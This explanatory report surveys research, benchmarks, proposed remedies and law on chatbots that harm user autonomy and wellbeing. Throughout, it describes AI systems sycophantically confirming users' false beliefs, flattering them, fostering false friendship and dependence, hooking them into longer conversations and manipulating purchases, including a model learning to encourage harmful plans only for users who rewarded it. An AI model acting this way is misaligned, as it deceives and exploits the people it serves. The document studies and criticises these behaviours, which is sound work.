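The donated chats are better evidence of what people discuss than of how common each topic is. They include fantasy role-play, romance, arguments about music and, in some cases, suicidal thoughts. Donors were more likely than other participants to be single, to confide in chatbots and to have low wellbeing. The text and table in the published supplement contradict each other on whether donors used chatbots more or less than other participants. The researchers adjusted for who donated, but only using a few characteristics, such as age, gender and relationship status.

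### Signs of weakened autonomy in Claude conversations

Anthropic has looked for harm in conversations that people had for their own reasons. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. They then looked for signs that this had happened:

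| Risk | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.048% |
| Handing over moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | None found |
| Handing over personal decisions | The user lets Claude make many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

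Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The false beliefs usually started with users rather than with Claude. A user would voice a suspicion, Claude would agree, the user would add to it, and Claude would agree again. Some users came to believe that they were under surveillance or that they were prophets. In other conversations, Claude wrote all of a user's romantic messages and told them when to send each one.

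These rates could be too low, because the software could find harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who regrets a message to their sister may never tell Claude. They could also be too high, because severe cases are so rare that a few errors would inflate the rate. If the software wrongly flagged three harmless conversations in every 10,000 as severe, they would make up about 40% of the severe cases of false belief. The researchers report that over 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

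In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. This is understandable, because someone who asks for a ready-made message to an ex-partner, for example, and gets one has received what they asked for.

In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who had acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even after losing money or ending relationships.

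Risky conversations also became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have trusted Claude more, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

### When ratings miss the harm

Developers usually collect ratings straight after a reply, when several of these problems can't be seen. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer chatbots had an 11-point advantage after the first conversation but only a four-point advantage after twenty. If the trend had continued in a straight line, the advantage would have disappeared after about six weeks. Training on first impressions therefore rewards warmth more than users would after getting to know the product.

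Asking users later would correct that mistake and identify many of those who regretted sending a message, but it would miss people who still believed in the conspiracy, or someone who never apologised to a friend and still felt in the right. Like Alice, the hypothetical user whose assistant comforted her until she no longer wanted to eat well, they might still give the chatbot the top rating a year later. To detect these cases, a developer would need evidence besides the user's opinion, such as whether the belief was true or how the friend saw the quarrel.

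Adding other goals to the training does not guarantee protection either. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It still sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that posed more risk to the user's autonomy. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, is consistent with this finding, though the update also made other changes.

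However, none of these studies trained a chatbot on users' ratings and then followed its users. They show that users' approval and welfare can diverge, and the company experiments show that training on approval changes a chatbot's behaviour. It is reasonable to infer that such training causes approval and welfare to diverge on a large scale, but no one has measured the whole process.

### What nobody has measured

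Both long trials lasted four weeks, which is long enough for novelty to wear off but too short for someone to drift away from a friend, lose confidence in their own judgement or form a habit lasting several years. Participants also talked to the chatbots for a few minutes a day because researchers paid or asked them to. Neither trial had a group that avoided chatbots altogether, although the people who talked to Kirk and colleagues' AI only once nearly did.

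The outcomes were mostly answers to questionnaires. Researchers have rarely checked these against what people did, such as how often they met friends, how they slept or whether couples stayed together after a quarrel. They have hardly ever asked the other people in a user's life. The trials recruited adults from the general population, so they provide little evidence about teenagers or people in a mental health crisis, for whom the risks may be greatest and an experiment hardest to justify.

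Even less is known about sales and service bots. The retail experiments tracked returns for a year and the debt-collection study tracked repayments for about as long, but none of them included questions about customers' wellbeing. No study has followed people who bought something on a chatbot's advice to find out months later whether they had needed it, could afford it or would take the same advice again.

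## Criticism of chatbot design, proposed remedies and law

Few studies follow users long enough to measure lasting harm, so much of the criticism of chatbots comes from experts who inspect the products. They identify and classify features that seem to serve the operator against the user's interests, and argue that these could cause harm because similar features have done so elsewhere. The remedies they and others propose range from changes in training to outside audits, and most are untested. Existing law mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users and places few limits on what a company trains it to do.

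### Classifying dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design feature that benefits a business by leading users into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a website may let visitors accept tracking cookies with one click but require several clicks to refuse them.

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, looked for such features in general assistants and companion apps. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy organisation, published their report in May. They worked in five steps:

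1. They collected dark patterns that earlier researchers had described in other technologies, such as websites, games and social networks.
2. They kept the ones that could apply to chatbots.
3. They worked out how each might appear in a chatbot and how it might affect users.
4. They looked for examples in press reports and current products, sometimes by typing in prompts themselves.
5. They sorted the patterns into groups.

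This produced 37 patterns in five groups:

| Group | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | 9 | Meta AI promised to keep a user's secret, although people working for the company may read chats |
| Misleading information | 8 | ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button for "keep chatting" and small, plain text for the way out |
| Reducing autonomy to increase engagement | 4 | Replika rewards users who log in every day for a week |
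| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A companion app called Cute AI pleaded with a user not to "leave cruelly" |
| Pressure to spend money | 9 | Replika allegedly sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could open |

The argument for each pattern is an analogy. Social networks, for example, keep people scrolling because their feeds never end. ChatGPT has sometimes ended a reply with a teaser, such as an offer to reveal something if the user wants to know, which may also keep people longer than they intended. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot user has to do something to continue, unlike someone watching videos that play automatically. There is also some direct evidence for this pattern, because a similar hook kept people talking to a companion chatbot after they had said goodbye.

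Some of the classifications are debatable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, both replied with questions about the size of the room, the user's existing furniture and the budget. The report presents this as pushing people to share more than they intended, but a good shop assistant would ask the same questions. The report also counts hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as a dark pattern, though many of them benefit nobody. Joshi and colleagues include unintended behaviour because it can affect users in the same way as deliberate design. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix, but it means that finding a pattern is not evidence that a company planned it.

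A taxonomy also cannot show how often something happens or what effect it has. One screenshot shows that Meta AI can promise secrecy, but not that it usually does. The researchers warn that a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently next time. They had not seen chatbots use some of the patterns, such as making users pay to keep existing memories or showing people advertisements when they are emotionally vulnerable.

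Researchers have to watch what people do to measure the effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment designed for this. Participants plan a trip or research a presentation with a chatbot that tries a dark pattern at five set points in each task. After each attempt, they accept or decline its suggestion, or choose between named brands.

### Counting dark patterns

Benchmarks, which put the same test to many models, can measure how often a model behaves badly under chosen conditions. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, used 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour. They wrote some by hand and had language models generate more. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three language models judged the replies:

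| Behaviour | Average of 14 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text when rewriting it | 79% | 84% | 52% |
| Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% | 41% | 84% |
| Producing harmful content | 55% | 32% | 80% |
| Posing as a person | 35% | 1% | 33% |
| Favouring its maker's products | 29% | 22% | 63% |
| Sycophancy | 13% | 3% | 16% |
| **Average** | **48%** | **30%** | **55%** |

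The researchers designed the prompts to elicit dark patterns, so the 48% figure does not show that half of ordinary conversations contain one. The differences between models are more informative, since every model received the same prompts. Even these are uncertain, because the judges were among the models tested, and the Gemini judge was more lenient than the others when Gemini models favoured Google. Kran and colleagues call the category for false friendship "user retention", but it does not measure whether users keep using the chatbot.

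All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation, used its HumaneBench benchmark to test 15 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The benchmark has 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight, and scores replies from −1 to 1 on eight principles, including respect for users' attention and their long-term wellbeing. Each model answered under three conditions: with its default settings, with instructions to follow the principles, and with instructions to disregard them.

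*Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. However, most became actively harmful when told to disregard the principles. ForkLog puts the share at 67%, ten of the 15. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well. An earlier news report, *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*, gives the share as 71% of 14 models, which is also ten. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lowest for respecting attention, at −0.94.

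HumaneBench includes an explicit instruction to ignore people's wellbeing. Building Humane Technology meant it to simulate users who steer a chatbot away from its safeguards, but it more closely resembles an instruction an operator might put in a system prompt. Read this way, HumaneBench tests whether the model's maker has set limits that an operator cannot remove, and most makers had not.

Some newer models have improved on at least one test. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew up a design code with advice from psychologists and safety practitioners, then tested 26 models against it using 969 opening messages. About a third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were rewritten versions of real ones. Grok-3 broke the code in 67.3% of checks, but Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke it in 13.8%, the lowest rate of any model. The rate for Claude Opus models fell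 only slightly between February and September 2026, from 30.8% to 28.6%, while the open-weight models stayed at around 60%.

These rates are also higher than in everyday use, because the researchers selected messages that had already led older models to break the code. The code covers behaviour that varies widely in seriousness, from a model presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships to a model saying "we" in a way that implies it is human.

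The largest of these tests, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It adapted criteria from 26 benchmarks and tested ten recent models in conversations of up to six turns. On the criteria from HumaneBench, the models showed the helpful behaviour 64.4% of the time but avoided the harmful behaviour only 34.0% of the time. On a criterion about inviting the user to continue or come back, they passed in 1.7% of conversations.

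A language model played the users and was instructed to persist and change tactics if the chatbot resisted, so the results reflect the chatbots' behaviour under pressure. The criterion about inviting users back also seems broad enough to include an ordinary offer of further help. When several outside experts judged the same conversations on four of the HumaneBench criteria, pairs of them agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. Small differences between models mean little when experts disagree this often about what counts as harmful.

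Short tests can also miss harm that builds up over time. One of HumaneBench's developers acknowledges in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that testing single replies does not show whether a chatbot encourages dependence over a relationship.

### Setting a minimum standard of helpfulness

One proposed remedy is to keep training on users' approval but forbid the model to gain approval by becoming less helpful. When Meta trained its assistant on hearts, it gave each reward a weight, so enough hearts could compensate for a less helpful reply. With a minimum standard, the aim would instead be:

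Maximise approval, subject to helpfulness ≥ h

In the earlier illustration of Meta's training, a large enough weight on hearts favoured a reply that scored 0.74 for helpfulness over one that scored 0.80. Setting h at 0.78 would rule out the less helpful reply, however many hearts it was likely to get. The developer could still choose the reply that people liked best among those that met the standard.

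The standard needs to apply to every reply, because an average can hide a few very bad ones. If h is 0.80 and a chatbot gives 98 users replies worth 0.82 and two users replies worth 0.10, its average is 0.806 and it passes. The same pattern appeared in Williams and colleagues' simulations, where a model learned to encourage harmful plans only in the 2% of users who rewarded it.

Han and colleagues suggested a version of this remedy for Meta's assistant but did not test it. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who filtered training data. The filter often helped, but the booking chatbot switched to a subtler form of manipulation. A minimum standard would probably have the same weakness, because it relies on a model to score helpfulness, and training rewards the chatbot for finding replies that this model overrates.

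### Asking users later

Developers could also ask people days or weeks later whether a chatbot's advice had served them well. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* as part of a broader proposal for assistants that give personal advice. They want developers to use the answers first to evaluate models and then, if the answers prove reliable, to train them.

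In one of their examples, a user keeps asking what a romantic interest's ambiguous messages mean, and each time the assistant says the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is reasonable and comforting, so none would get a bad rating. Over several weeks, however, the replies could help the user avoid facing the truth.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train a better model, from cheapest to most expensive. The first is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or consider another person's view. The second is to train another model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is to collect outcomes and train the assistant to prefer conversations that people later regretted less.

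None of the three proposals has test results. A major technical difficulty is that one answer, given a month later, has to serve as feedback on perhaps fifty replies, with no indication of which ones mattered. The answer may also reflect other things that happened to the user that month. People who answer may differ from those who don't, and people whose views the chatbot has changed may sincerely report that it served them well.

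Sales and service bots might be a better place to start, because some of their outcomes are matters of fact. A shop could ask a customer after three weeks whether her washing machine works and what the repair cost. Her answers would reveal that the advice to run the drain cycle again was useless, but not that a replacement was unnecessary, since the new machine would work.

Follow-up questions also require the company to keep a record of the conversation and a way to contact the user, whereas Joshi and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups must be voluntary and protect privacy, which would make them safer but make the answers less representative of users as a whole.

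### The objection that this is paternalistic

Anderson and colleagues want every major provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that optimises for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

One objection is that the company would be deciding what is good for people. Someone who asks for help drafting an angry resignation letter may not want a lecture on financial security, and people disagree about how much money, family, faith and pleasure matter. A company could also present its own interests as concern for the user, for example by deciding that a subscriber needs another month of coaching for their wellbeing.

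Anderson and colleagues reply that users would have to opt in, could overrule the assistant or leave the mode at any time, and would get a brief reason, related to their own goals, whenever it disagreed with them. They concede that some paternalism remains because defaults and labels still steer people, and they want outsiders to audit those choices too.

This answers much of the objection, especially since a company that trains its chatbot on daily use or thumbs-up ratings has also chosen an objective for its users, usually without telling them. But a more voluntary mode will protect fewer people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the chatbot that took their side and often called it objective, so those who most need a coach may see no reason to choose one.

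### Limits on memory, prompts and messages

Operators can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining the model. Joshi and colleagues recommend letting conversations end naturally, making it easy to opt out or delete data, and showing people how much time they spend on the service. They also want simulated emotion to stay off unless users switch it on. Huang and colleagues' code adds limits on notifications and support for users who want to restrict their time, though their benchmark cannot test either.

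The strongest evidence concerns replies to a goodbye. The hook tested by De Freitas and colleagues kept people talking without making them expect to enjoy the conversation more, so banning such hooks would probably save users some time with little loss to them. It is less clear that removing every follow-up question would help, because some of them establish what the user needs.

Limits on memory involve a more difficult trade-off. A chatbot that doesn't store past conversations has less information about which customers are lonely, gullible or willing to overpay, but it also has no record of the fixes a customer has already tried, such as cleaning a filter. As a compromise, a service bot could store details of a customer's appliances and repairs but not her moods. There is little evidence on how limiting memory or unprompted messages affects people's wellbeing, although a company could find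 out by applying these limits to a random group of users for a few months.

### Separating promotion from advice

The eBook experiment is unusually good evidence for keeping promotion out of a chatbot's advice. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, and "Sponsored" labels did little to reduce it, so operators can protect customers better by removing the instruction than by disclosing it.

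For general assistants, this means keeping advertisements outside the answer, as OpenAI says it does. In a shop's own chatbot, the model that answers questions could be given no data on which products earn the most, while the shop displayed its promotions separately. Joshi and colleagues would go further and deny paid content any advantage in placement. They also say that companion apps should not mention the user's bond with the chatbot when selling a subscription.

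### Outside audits

Outsiders can already test a model, but they usually cannot see the operator's system prompt, the weights used in training or the results of A/B tests. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the hidden prompts in commercial chatbots. An auditor with access to all three could check whether an operator had told its chatbot to push a product, or released a version because it kept people talking.

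Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for and to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update. Such tests might have revealed the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update. Building Humane Technology plans a certificate for humane AI systems.

Companies can train their models to pass a published test without otherwise improving them. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping 229 longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the opening messages became public, had the lowest rates of violations on both the public messages and the secret conversations. This suggests that their improvement was not limited to the published messages, but it does not show that users were better off.

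### Rules in force and rules proposed

Several laws already apply to parts of this conduct, and legislators have proposed others:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Conduct it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Deceptive or unfair business practices, such as false promises of privacy |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Posing as human, handling of suicidal thoughts, some protections for minors |
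| EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned, not yet law | Expected to cover dark patterns and addictive design |
| US Youth AI Privacy Act | Bill | Chatbot advertising to minors |

None of the rules in force directly limits what a company may train a chatbot to maximise. An early version of California's law came closer, as it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

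The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. These could include a chatbot's failure to disclose a commission or its false promise to keep a secret. The agency can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Flattery is harder to challenge on either ground because it may contain no factual claim and its harm is hard to measure.

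In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. The companies it questioned included OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet (Axios, *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). Unlike most of the law, the inquiry addresses business incentives, since the FTC asked how companies make money from engagement as well as how they test for harm to children. But the inquiry is a study, and the FTC does not accuse any of the companies in it of breaking the law.

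California's law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators who know that a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by violations can sue. However, the law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it does not apply to most sales and service systems in this field.

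The EU's ban covers AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. In both cases, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban would almost certainly not cover steering someone towards one free eBook, but it might cover pushing payday loans on people who cannot repay them. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Companies may therefore no longer conceal that a sales caller is an AI, a practice that greatly increased sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

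The European Commission planned to propose the Digital Fairness Act in late 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so any new duties are probably years away. The Act could cover designs that waste people's time or money without causing harm serious enough for the AI Act.

US Senator Edward Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in 2026 after questioning seven AI companies about their safeguards on advertising. Ji and colleagues report that the act would ban chatbot advertising to minors. It would not stop companies from training chatbots to prolong conversations with minors.

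### Rulings and lawsuits

A company can be responsible for what its chatbot says even if nobody approved the statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

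This small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning fits many customer-service chatbots. The woman whom a chatbot charged £90 for a repair her guarantee covered could make a similar argument if she discovered the mistake. The ruling would not help a customer whose chatbot said only true things about an expensive machine but did not mention the cheaper one.

Other lawsuits concern the design of the chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT began by helping with his homework, became his confidant and contributed to his death, and that OpenAI designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility. The family of Juliana Peralta, who was 13, made similar allegations against Character.AI. By December 2025, Rumage had counted nearly a dozen lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed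 to a user's death.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that the company's design had made her 14-year-old son dependent on a chatbot before he died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including one that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several other cases, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

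Design-defect claims may address training objectives more directly than any rule in force. A family can demand internal documents to show that a design was defective, and these might reveal what the company measured, which version it chose to release and whether its staff had objected.
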